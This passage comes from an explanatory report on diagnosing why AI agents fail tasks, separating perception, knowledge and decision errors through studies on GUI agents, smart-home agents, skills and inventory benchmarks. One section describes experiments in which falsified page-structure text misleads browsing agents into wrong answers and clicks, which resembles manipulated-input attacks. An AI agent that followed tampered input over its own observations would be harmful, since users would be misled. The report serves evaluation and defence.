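The simplest test is a reading probe, in which the investigator asks the model only what the input shows. Here, that means giving it the scan at its original resolution and asking for the total, with no payment to make. If the model answers £1,370 in most of several attempts, it can't read the digit reliably, and a perception error is the likely cause. A correct answer is weaker evidence because it shows only that the model can read the total when directed to it. The model may still have misread the total during the run, when it had a long context and other work to do. Investigators can still use correct answers as part of a case that the agent chose badly.

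Another test is true-perception replacement, in which the investigator supplies the correct values and re-runs the agent. Here, the investigator adds "total: £1,870" as text and resumes the run before the payment. If the agent now pays £1,670, a misreading probably contributed to the failure. If it still pays the wrong amount, there is another problem, but the agent may also have misread the total. For example, an agent that misreads the 8 and doesn't know what a credit note does will fail both times. The typed total might also help by drawing attention to the right number, so it is worth comparing this with a run in which the investigator only tells the agent to look at the total.

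The third test suits agents that receive the same information in two forms. The investigator changes one form and keeps the other fixed. For example, a browsing agent often gets both a screenshot and the page's structure, which is a text description of its buttons, fields and labels. If the investigator changes a label in the structure but not in the screenshot, the agent's answer shows which source it used. This can expose a failure that a reading probe would miss, where the agent can read the screenshot but relies on a different value in the text.

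### When the screenshot and the structure disagree

In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 735 probes for this third test. Each is a question about one fact on a real screen, such as the text on a button, and the correct answer is always what the screenshot shows. Of these, 120 are about text on web pages, 110 are about icons and other controls on phones and desktops, and 225 come from live websites where the two sources already differed. The other 280 are about whether a phone screen shows an item that its structure lists.

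In one probe, a button reads "Reservations" and the researchers changed its entry in the structure to "Budget Truck". They compared answers across several conditions:

| Condition | Screenshot | Structure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | True value | True value | Whether the model can answer the question |
| Pixels only | True value | Withheld | Whether it can read the screenshot |
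| Structure only | Withheld | Shown | Whether it can read the structure |
| Structure swap | True value | False value | Which source its answer follows |
| Pixel swap | False value | True value | Whether a change in the image affects the answer |
| Re-render | True value, redrawn | True value | Whether redrawing alone affects the answer |
| Natural conflict | Unedited | Unedited but different | Whether the effect occurs without edits |
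| No evidence | Target hidden | Withheld | What the model guesses |

The model chooses from fixed options, so a program can score the answers without a judge. The main measure is the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG). Let C be the set of probes that the model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. Then

PFG = (probes in C where the model gives the false value under structure swap) ÷ (all probes in C)

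Suppose a model faces ten probes and answers nine correctly from the screenshot alone. Under structure swap, it gives the false value four times, on three of those nine probes and on the one it had misread. The gap is 3 ÷ 9, or about 0.33. The misread probe doesn't count, since the model may have followed the structure there only because it couldn't read the screen.

On the 120 web-text probes, seven models had image-only accuracies of 0.85 to 0.93, yet their gaps ranged from 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.75 for InternVL3-8B. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.51. So most wrong answers under structure swap were about text the models could read.

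A model might still have answered the image-only question from the surrounding page without reading the target. To check this, Zhang and colleagues showed four open models a tight crop of the target. The models read 91% to 93% of the crops correctly, and recalculating the gap on those probes changed it by at most 0.06. All four read the crops better than the full screenshots. An investigator who tests reading with a crop may therefore rule out a misreading even though the agent would have missed the same item on a full screen.

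The researchers traced much of the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to a single copied value. When they blanked out the false value in the model's input, the model's answer switched back to the screenshot's value in 63% of cases, compared with 3% when they blanked out random parts of the structure.

The same thing happens on unedited pages. Zhang and colleagues saved the structure of live pages, waited for tickers, clocks and counters to update, and then took the screenshot. On 42 such probes from 11 sites, the four open models gave the outdated value 38% to 88% of the time. They were rarely misled when the structure only described an item in different words than the screen did.

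Agents seldom recovered from such a mistake in longer tasks. In a set of simple web tasks, the researchers falsified the structure at the first step only. Agents that followed the false text succeeded in at most 3% of tasks that needed two or more steps, compared with 41% to 63% of single-step tasks. The tasks allowed at most six clicks, and a wrong first click often changed the page in a way the agent didn't undo, so agents with more clicks and an easy way back might recover more often.

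### Wrong beliefs that are not perception errors

An agent that answers "Budget Truck" is wrong about the screen but has read the structure accurately. It relied on the wrong one of two conflicting sources. The primary cause is an outside fault if the structure was out of date, or manipulated input if someone tampered with it.

The agent may have contributed to the failure, since the true value was also in its input. If it overlooked the screenshot, it made a perception error. If it noticed the conflict and knew which source to trust but used the other, it made a decision error. If nobody had told it which source to trust, a knowledge error is more likely.

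GPT-5.4 seems to be strongly affected by the standard prompt's lack of a rule about which source to trust. Its gap on web text fell from 0.51 to 0.05 when the researchers added an instruction that the screenshot was authoritative. The missing rule also complicates the comparison with people. Two annotators who saw both sources followed the structure only about 3% of the time, but unlike the models, they were asked to pick the value on the screen.

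A similar instruction had little effect on four open models that had to act by choosing an element from the structure's list. When the labels of two elements were swapped, these models still clicked the wrongly labelled one in 92% to 97% of web probes. Two specialised agents that acted by giving screen coordinates followed the false text in only 2% to 7% of probes. A model may read the screen correctly and still click the wrong button because of how its scaffold makes it act.

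Ignoring the structure altogether isn't a good remedy, because a correct structure can help when the screen is hard to read. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the target on the screen, two models' accuracy fell to 54% and 59%. Adding a correct structure raised it to 95% and 100%.

### Giving a smart-home agent the true values

True-perception replacement is easiest in a simulation, where the program already has a record of what the agent should have perceived. In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control household devices in response to spoken requests. Many requests make sense only in context. A user may point at a lamp and say "turn that off", complain about a humming noise, or refer to "my room".

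The researchers gave one model, Qwen3-Omni-Think, tools for perceiving the scene, such as programs that locate people and sounds. They then replaced the tools' estimates with true values from the simulator. Goal accuracy is the share of requests the agent handled correctly.

| Setup | Identified the right device | Goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No perception tools | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary tools | 65.8% | 47.1% |
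| Tools that return true values | 69.5% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary tools, with learned guidance on when to use them | 70.9% | 54.1% |

Giving the agent true values raised goal accuracy by four percentage points over the error-prone tools, and by only 3.2 points over no tools. Almost half the requests still failed. Guidance on using the error-prone tools helped more than true values did, which suggests that the agent often failed to gather the right evidence or to use what it had.

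The four points probably understate the role of perception. Jung and colleagues list true values for people's locations, head directions and the positions of sounds, but not for pointing gestures or speakers' identities, which many requests depended on. The agent also could benefit from the correction only if it called a tool.

Qwen3-Omni-Think achieved the goal in 72.8% of cases where it identified the right device and 1.3% of cases where it didn't. But agents sometimes picked the wrong device because they hadn't sought the information they needed, rather than because they had misperceived their input. Some attributed a refrigerator's alarm to the microwave because they assumed that microwaves are what usually beep, and didn't check whether either device's alarm was on. Others never looked up which room belonged to the speaker.

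### Auditing what the agent read

Investigators can also compare each value an agent used with the screen it came from. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AppSim-Bench*, did this by hand for part of a benchmark of 557 tasks in simulated phone apps. They didn't use a model as the judge, because a model prone to misreading can't reliably detect another model's misreadings.

Feng and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 27 numerical tasks in a shopping app, chosen because its screens are full of prices, discounts and ratings. The three agents failed 62 of 81 attempts. In the 1,287 steps of those failed runs, the researchers found one error in reading or extracting a value. Because a single misread price can ruin a run, the share of failed runs with such an error is more informative than the share of steps, but it is also low, at one in 62. The researchers caution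 that other apps may give different results and that weaker agents may misread more often.

They attribute almost all the other failures to reasoning, but a low rate of misreading doesn't by itself show what went wrong. In a task from another app, agents had to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The correct total was 3,118.98, but every agent that reported a total gave a lower one, such as 1,698.98 or 2,868.98, apparently because it hadn't gone through the whole list.

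If an agent missed prices because it never scrolled down, those prices were not in its input, so it didn't make a perception error. Stopping early would be a decision error if the agent knew that the list continued, and perhaps a knowledge error if it didn't know how to check. An audit that only compares the values an agent read with those on its screen would not detect this failure.

### Misreading the screen or clicking the wrong place

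Agents that operate a screen can also identify the right button and miss it. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) separate this from misreading by checking which target the agent intended. If the agent's reasoning names the correct target but the click lands beside it, they record a grounding error. If the agent intended the wrong target, they record either a misunderstanding of the screen or a "cognitive failure", such as following the wrong plan.

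In one example, an agent misreads a spreadsheet and enters a formula under "Total Hours" instead of "Total Earned". In another, an agent intends to click the right menu item but clicks slightly off target. The rule depends on the agent's written reasoning, so it is hard to apply when the agent doesn't name its target.

Misreadings and grounding errors can respond differently to the same change. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier runs as a memory, misreadings on the desktop benchmark OSWorld fell from 73.1% to 69.6% of cases, while grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. A developer who counted both as perception errors could have missed the improvement in reading. The sample codebook separates them by counting grounding errors as knowledge errors.

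*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts grounding errors as perception errors, along with misjudging the state of the screen, inventing an element, and mistaking an element's properties or its relation to others. It has a separate group for reasoning errors, which includes ignoring instructions and contradicting the context. Like the sample codebook, it doesn't count a lack of information as an agent error if the screen never showed that information.

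*UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a broad definition of perception. It studied failures of two compact open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and GUI-Owl-7B, in phone apps, and attributed 59.3% of them to perception. These were element errors (31.5%), click errors (16.7%) and action errors (11.1%). If only element errors counted as perception, its share would be just slightly larger than that of planning (27.8%).

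### Why the studies give such different answers

The results look contradictory until we compare what each group of researchers measured:

| Study | Agents and tasks | What counted as perception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two compact open models in phone apps | Errors with elements, clicks and actions | 59.3% of failures |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini on desktop tasks | Misreading the screen, with misplaced clicks separate | 73.1% of cases, often alongside other errors |
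| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni-Think in a simulated home | Whatever improved when tools returned true values | 4 percentage points of goal accuracy |
| Feng and colleagues | Three larger models on numerical shopping tasks | A value misread or wrongly extracted from the screen | 1 error in 1,287 steps |

Model strength explains part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues warn that larger systems may fail differently from the compact models they studied. Training also matters. Jin and colleagues found that a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters made more perception errors, while a model of similar size trained to operate screens made more reasoning errors. Their judges were right on only 60% to 81% of expert-labelled examples, so the direction of this difference is more reliable than its size.

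Tasks also place different demands on perception. Printed prices are easier to read than the small icons without text that are common in phone apps. GPT-5.4-mini made grounding errors in 27.5% of cases on OSWorld but in 70% on WebForge, a web benchmark with many small click targets.

Choi and colleagues let a judge give each case several labels, and on OSWorld cognitive failures were even more common than misreadings, at 82.6% compared with 73.1%. Some of the misreadings may have had no effect on the result, so misreading may have caused fewer than 73.1% of the failures.

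Reading a clearly printed invoice total is similar to reading a price in the shopping app, which strong models almost never get wrong. A faint 8 on a scan is harder to read, and none of these studies gives an error rate for it. The company would have to measure that rate with reading probes on its own invoices, including the poor scans.

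## Checking whether the agent lacked the knowledge or skill

Suppose the invoice agent read both documents correctly but paid £1,870 without deducting the £200 credit note. It may not have known that a credit note reduces the amount due. But an agent that knew this rule could have made the same payment, so the investigator has to test what the agent knew and what it could do.

### Missing facts, missing skills and missing information

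A knowledge error can come from a missing fact or a missing skill. An agent that doesn't know what a credit note does is missing a fact. If it knows this but can't apply credit notes reliably, for example when one covers goods from five invoices with different tax rates, it is missing a skill. One sentence in the instructions can supply a fact, while a skill may require worked examples, a calculator or further training.

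Sometimes nobody gave the agent the information it needed. If the merchant agreed by phone to raise the credit to £250 and nobody wrote this down, the correct payment is £1,620, but no agent could have worked that out. This is an outside fault, like other gaps in a task's description. To check for it, the investigator can ask a competent person to do the task with only the material the agent had. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) took this precaution with a benchmark of simulated bank support. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that the listed documents and tools were enough for each one, and worked through at least one solution by hand.

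An agent may also lack information because it didn't fetch it. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, missing or unassembled information was the most common problem, accounting for 30.2% of failures. One agent noticed that an inspection clashed with a pickup and tried to ask about it on a day when its contact was unavailable. The task was not at fault, because the agent had 12 days left to ask again but never did.

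*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates a check of this kind for models that answer questions from retrieved text. The paper calls the text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. An investigator can run the check without knowing the correct answer, so it works on new failures. However, text that contains a false answer also counts as sufficient, so the check can't detect manipulation. The best-performing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

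Joren and colleagues found that models sometimes answered wrongly even when the text was sufficient. When it was insufficient, leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, mostly because they already knew the answer. Insufficient text therefore doesn't explain a failure by itself. The investigator also has to decide whether the agent should have already known the missing information, such as a basic rule of bookkeeping.

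### Supplying the fact and re-running

The most direct test is to resume the run several times from just before the payment with "a credit note reduces the amount due" added to the agent's input, and several times without it. If the agent pays £1,670 much more often with the sentence, its absence probably contributed to the failure. If the agent still pays £1,870 with it, adding the fact was not enough to correct the payment, but as in the test for misreadings, this doesn't rule out the suspected error.

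Shi and colleagues ran this test on agents that had to find a bank's rules among 698 documents. Without any documents, agents completed about 2% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% when it searched the documents through a terminal, and 39.7% when it received exactly the ones it needed. Better access to the rules would have prevented some failures, but about 60% of attempts failed even when the agent had every document it needed.

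How an investigator supplies the missing information also affects the result. When Shi and colleagues put all 698 documents into the prompt, the best models completed only about 12% of tasks, fewer than they did by searching. An investigator who pastes in a whole manual and sees the agent fail again might wrongly conclude that the missing rule had nothing to do with the failure.

A successful re-run can also mislead, because the added sentence, like a typed invoice total, may work as a hint. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, observed a related effect in 12 models answering questions about images and videos. They split each task into smaller questions and gave the models correct answers to these questions, wrong answers, or no answers. On tasks that mainly required reasoning, correct answers raised accuracy from 41% to 72%, but wrong answers also improved the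 scores of ten of the 12 models, which suggests that part of the benefit came from seeing how to break the problem down. If a neutral reminder, such as "check the credit note before paying", works as well as the rule itself, the agent probably knew the rule.

Hu and colleagues also measure how much of the failure a single fact repairs:

S = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ (1 − success rate without it)

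In one task, giving the models an intermediate answer raised accuracy from 27% to 65%. S is the gain of 0.38 divided by the original failure rate of 0.73, or about 0.52. The models did worse on another intermediate question, but giving them its answer helped less. The fact an agent is least likely to know is therefore not always the one that caused the failure.

Investigators can supply skills in a similar way. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents folders of instructions, scripts and examples for a class of tasks. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. It rose by 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models see fewer specialised scientific procedures in training. Automated checks rejected folders that included expected outputs or numbers specific to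 a task, because a folder that contained the solution would have made the test meaningless. An investigator who writes instructions after reading a failed run also risks including the solution, and should try the instructions on other invoices as well.

If the supplied skill doesn't help, the skill may be at fault. *SoK* (2026) reports that, in an earlier version of the benchmark, agents did worse on 16 of 84 tasks when given skills. The worst cases were tasks the model already did well, where the skill gave conflicting guidance. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that good skills helped less when agents had to choose them from among irrelevant ones, so the investigator should check in the trace that the agent opened the right file. How much skills help also depends on the scaffold. Li and colleagues found that skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate from 43.0% to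 61.2% in one scaffold and from 42.1% to 53.1% in another.

### Asking for the fact on its own

Another test is to ask the model in a fresh session whether a credit note changes the amount due. If its answers are consistently wrong, a knowledge error is likely. If they are right, the model has the fact but may have been unable to use it during the run.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used isolated questions to separate ignorance from errors that models make despite knowing the answer. They asked three small models each question six times. They classed a model as ignorant of a fact if it never gave the right answer, and as knowing the fact if it was right every time. They then repeated the known questions with altered prompts, and the models got 4% to 24% of them wrong. One model named the polar bear as Greenland's national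 animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual and precise answers. The researchers designed some of the prompts to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use.

An instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts. It corrected at most 3.2% of the errors that came from ignorance, because the instruction added no information.

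Later work showed that even six wrong answers may not mean that a model lacks the knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the text that preceded it on the original page, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might know where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them.

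When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. If the agent could reason during its run, the investigator should also let it reason when answering the isolated question, and try several wordings. A company's private rules are different because they were probably not in the model's training data.

A correct isolated answer can mislead in the opposite direction. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, told assistants with memory about 1,000 user preferences. They tested each preference with a direct question, such as whether the user had seasonal allergies, and with a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. With one memory system, Mem0, they found 722 cases in which the assistant answered the question correctly but did not take the preference into account in the task. They then re-ran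 the task with more help:

- In 30.7% of cases, showing the assistant the original conversation was enough. Its memory search had not found that conversation during the task.
- In another 53.0%, the assistant succeeded only when the preference was stated outright.
- In the remaining 16.2%, it still didn't act on the preference, which is closer to a decision error.

A question about allergies gives a memory system a much better search term than a request for a picnic does. The assistant could therefore recall the allergy when asked about it but not have that information during the task. The 53.0% may be too high as a measure of failure to understand the conversation, because stating the allergy beside the picnic request also gives a strong hint. An investigator can get closer to the original conditions by asking the isolated question in a copy of the run saved just before the mistake.

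### Repeating the unchanged task

If the agent fails once and then succeeds on an unchanged repeat, it can do the task with the information it had. The first failure was then at least partly due to chance, unless the success was a lucky guess. If it never succeeds, the number of attempts limits what the investigator can conclude. Let p be the true success rate. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the attempts are independent. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures, known as a one-sided 95% bound:

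p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | The true success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten failures in a row don't show that the agent is unable to do the task. An agent that pays one invoice in four correctly would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

Results from other tasks can strengthen the case. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six tasks never. An agent with a 45% chance of solving a task could still fail it five times in a row, but if all six tasks had success rates like that, the agent would probably have solved some of them at least once. The failures therefore probably had a more stable cause than chance. That cause could be missing knowledge, but a faulty grader or a fixed habit of choosing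 badly would produce the same pattern.

Other agents are less consistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some runs but not in others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs by coding agents and found that scores from single runs varied even with deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words turned off. It warns that a gain of two or three percentage points may be noise. A gain that small after giving the agent a fact may also be noise.

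Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a consistent and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct payment is £1,670. An agent that always pays £1,870 has a squared error of 200² = 40,000, all from bias. An agent that pays £1,870 half the time and £1,470 the other half has the same squared error, but all from variance.

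Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their error. This held even among attempts at the same task. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. A single failure in a long run is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacked knowledge.

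Paying the same wrong amount every time suggests a missing rule more strongly than paying varying wrong amounts does. But splitting the squared error into systematic and random parts can't identify the cause by itself, since an agent that doesn't know a rule may guess differently each time, and one that knows it may repeatedly make the same bad choice. The investigator also has to record the actual payments. If the record shows only pass or fail for each run of one task, the random share of the squared error equals the success rate, so the calculation adds no information.

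### Trying an easier version or a better prompt

An easier version of the task tests only the disputed rule. The investigator might give the agent an invoice for £100, a credit note for £20 and no other work. If the agent pays £80, it has the fact and the basic skill, but it may still be unable to handle the longer task. Failure on the easier version is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than the original failure, because fewer other things can go wrong.

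One easy invoice is not enough. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends testing groups of similar items, since a single failure can result from chance, ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer. The investigator could use 20 easy invoices with credit notes and 20 without. Failures only in the first group would suggest that the agent has trouble with the rule on credit notes.

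The investigator can keep the task the same but ask the agent to show its calculation, give it more time to reason or provide a calculator. If the agent then succeeds, the original set-up was holding it back. The new prompt must not mention the rule, since that would give the agent the fact being tested. If the agent still fails, the result applies only to the prompts and tools tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities, argues that any such claim describes only a test configuration unless it specifies these details. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which set-up mattered more than model version on some agent tasks.

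### Why "could not" is harder to establish than "could"

One genuine success is enough to show that an agent could do a task under the conditions of that run. Showing that it could not would require ruling out every prompt, tool and further attempt that might have worked. *A Logic of Inability* (2026), a paper in formal logic, similarly defines a group as unable to bring about a result if no joint action available to it would guarantee that result, whatever others do. A failed run shows which action the agent took, but not whether a better one was available.

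Even a very large number of failed attempts may not show that a model lacks a fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong one but did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts. By the formula above, 1,000 failures put the success rate below about 0.3%, which shows only that the model almost never gives the answer under those conditions.

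The annotator can usually make a narrower claim, that giving the agent the missing fact makes the error less likely. For example, the agent might pay the wrong amount in all 30 runs with the original instructions, pay the right amount in 27 of 30 with the rule on credit notes added, and do no better with a neutral reminder instead. Those results support the label "knowledge error" and give the company good reason to add the rule, even if the model had the rule stored but could not recall it.

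## Checking whether the agent chose badly

If an investigator has found no manipulation, misreading or gap in knowledge, the agent may have made a bad choice. Under the sample codebook, the investigator can label the failure a "decision error" only if they also name a better action and show that the agent could have recognised it as better at the time.

### Judging a choice by what the agent could know

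The payment system warns the agent that the merchant's invoice lists more boxes than the warehouse received. If the company had no policy of holding such payments, the agent would have to weigh the costs itself. Holding the payment means a late fee of £20. Paying costs nothing extra if the missing boxes are on their way, but £400 if they are lost, which happens one time in ten. Paying therefore has an expected cost of 0.1 × £400 = £40, which is more than the late fee, so the agent should hold. Holding is a good choice even though, nine times out of ten, the boxes will turn up and the company will have paid the fee for nothing.

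Researchers judge choices against a reference policy, a rule or program that picks a good action at each step. A fair reference has only the information the agent had, while a privileged reference also has hidden information. In this example, the privileged reference knows where the boxes are, so it pays when they are on their way and holds when they are lost, at an expected cost of only 0.1 × £20 = £2. Judged against the privileged reference, an agent that always holds chooses wrongly nine times out of ten, although no agent with the same information could do better.

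| Agent's action | Expected cost | Excess over the privileged reference | Part due to the choice | Part due to missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | £20 | £18 | £0 | £18 |
| Pay | £40 | £38 | £20 | £18 |

Only the £20 in the second row is evidence of a bad choice. An investigator who used the privileged reference would blame the agent for another £18 whatever it did.

A fair reference also needs the same options as the agent. If the agent could have checked the courier's tracking page for free, checking was the best action, and either holding or paying without checking first was a bad choice.

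### Ordering stock for 26 weeks

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a benchmark built around a fair reference. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and has to keep the total cost down. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks, while shipping it by air costs $15 and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit on the shelf or in transit costs $1 a week.

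The agent can't directly observe six conditions that drive these costs: demand, a supplier's reliability, the freight market, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. It sees only signs of them in a weekly report, and some signs are deliberately ambiguous. For example, the number of ships passing through the canal drops just as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. The agent must give written reasons with every order, so each run contains 26 statements of what the agent believed.

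Its orders never affect the hidden conditions. Deb and Krishnan could therefore generate all 26 weeks in advance and put different policies through exactly the same events. They compared each agent with two:

- **The floor** tops up stock to a fixed level every week and ignores the signs.
- **The fair reference** receives the same weekly report as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the cheapest action from a short list.

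The skill score places the agent between them:

skill = (cost of floor − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of floor − cost of reference)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the floor, and 1 means it matched the reference. In one scenario, spending was $9,101 for the floor, $6,932 on average for the reference and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude's spending was $562 below the floor, compared with $2,169 for the reference, so its score was 562 ÷ 2,169, or about 0.26.

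Deb and Krishnan calculated two more measures from the agent's written reasons. The detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the agent's first mention of it. The knowing-doing rate is the share of weeks in which stock ran out even though the agent had correctly named a current problem. A small language model judged which problems the agent had named, using only the written reasons. The researchers ran four models once on each of 50 scenarios.

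| Model | Problems detected | Mean detection lag | Mean skill score | Scenarios where it spent less than the floor | Knowing-doing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |

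All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began. But two of them, the two with the shortest detection lags, scored below a rule that ignores every sign of a problem.

The models made opposite mistakes. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed congestion at the port in week 16 and skipped its sea order. In week 22 it had no stock but ordered nothing, because it counted on 104 units in transit to cover the coming weeks, although they were stuck behind the congestion. Four weeks with empty shelves cost it $660 to $823 each. The reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week closure of the canal. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 units when it already had 117 in transit and customers were buying about 20 a week. It was still paying for these decisions after the canal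 reopened, and the run scored −1.45.

Because of such overreactions, the knowing-doing rate can't be used to rank the models. An agent that overspends on protection seldom runs out of stock, so its rate looks good. The rate also depends on how serious the problems are. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the problem weeks it had diagnosed but in only 19% of those it had missed, probably because a severe problem is easier to notice and harder to withstand. When stock runs out, the mistake may also have been in an order placed several weeks earlier.

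Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures come mainly from choosing actions rather than estimating the hidden conditions. The evidence supports this, but not all of the shortfall consists of decision errors as the four-cause scheme defines them. The reference uses the true probabilities of each event, whereas the agent gets only a description in words. An agent can also name a problem correctly but misjudge how long it will last. Claude Sonnet 5 may have counted the trapped units as cover because it lacked skill in planning stock, which would be a knowledge error. The models did worst at turning a correct diagnosis into full shelves when problems lasted for weeks, and Deb and Krishnan say that explaining this would require further interventions, such as prompts that coach the agent to track its beliefs.

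### Right about the facts, wrong in the action

Researchers had found the same pattern in a simpler setting a year earlier. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave the model Gemma2 27B a row of buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses. They asked it to work out a standard formula that favours buttons with high rewards so far but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and then to act on the result. The model's reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the second figure at 64%.)

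Another of their experiments suggests a fix. When the set-up made the model try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the formula. The model's weakness was therefore that it didn't seek out information about rewards, since it could use that information well enough once it had it. Gemma2 is a small model by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents.

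*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) looked for this pattern in models that score a list of possible actions in a single pass and return the highest-scoring one, leaving no reasoning to inspect. For each of 19,663 situations from household simulations, customer service, web browsing and other tasks, the researchers asked the model for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded. They judged whether an action was correct using only what the agent had already seen. For instance, if the agent had not yet found an object it needed, the correct actions were those that would reveal unexplored places.

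For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model included for comparison, had the highest share. These shares are high partly because the models usually got the facts right. GPT-6.1 did so in 94% of situations, so most of its errors would fall there even if misreading had no effect on its choices. But it chose wrongly in 29.9% of the situations where it got at least one fact wrong, almost three times the 10.5% rate where it got them all right.

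A wrong action after correct answers is evidence of a bad choice only if the questions covered everything the choice depended on. Li and colleagues propose a check for this that doesn't involve the model. Group together all the situations that have the same correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The questions are sufficient for that group if

G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅,

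which means that at least one action is correct in every situation in the group. For the invoice agent, questions about the total and the credit note would fail this check. Two invoices can have the same answers to both, but the agent should pay one and hold the other because of a warning that no question mentioned.

The researchers then generated situations that pass the check. Some models could read every fact and choose perfectly when given a list of the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both from the trace. Giving them their own factual answers recovered 15 to 28 points, and a short program that combined those answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time. So these models' difficulty was in combining facts they could already extract.

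In the original situations, by contrast, supplying the correct facts added at most seven points for all but two systems. In a household simulation, naming the next sub-goal added 16 points for one model, while no set of facts added more than five. Li and colleagues therefore say that a wrong action after correct answers doesn't show that the failure was purely in deciding, and that their results don't reveal the model's internal computation.

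### A two-by-two table of knowing and acting

An agent can also act correctly without knowing why. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, count both kinds of mismatch, using 1,076 tasks in which the agent has to decide whether it needs outside tools. In one session they ask the model which tools the task requires, and in another they let it do the task and record the tools it uses. Each task then falls into one of four cells: right on both, right only in its judgement, right only in its action, or wrong on both. Their directional gap is

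gap = % right only in judgement − % right only in action

A positive gap means that the model's judgement was better than its behaviour. The table shows five of their results.

| Model and type of task | Right on both | Right only in judgement | Right only in action | Wrong on both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard version, tools needed | 53.23% | 43.87% | 1.29% | 1.61% | +42.58 |
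| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version, tools needed | 92.16% | 4.31% | 2.35% | 1.18% | +1.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard version, no tools needed | 6.03% | 23.12% | 14.57% | 56.28% | +8.55 |
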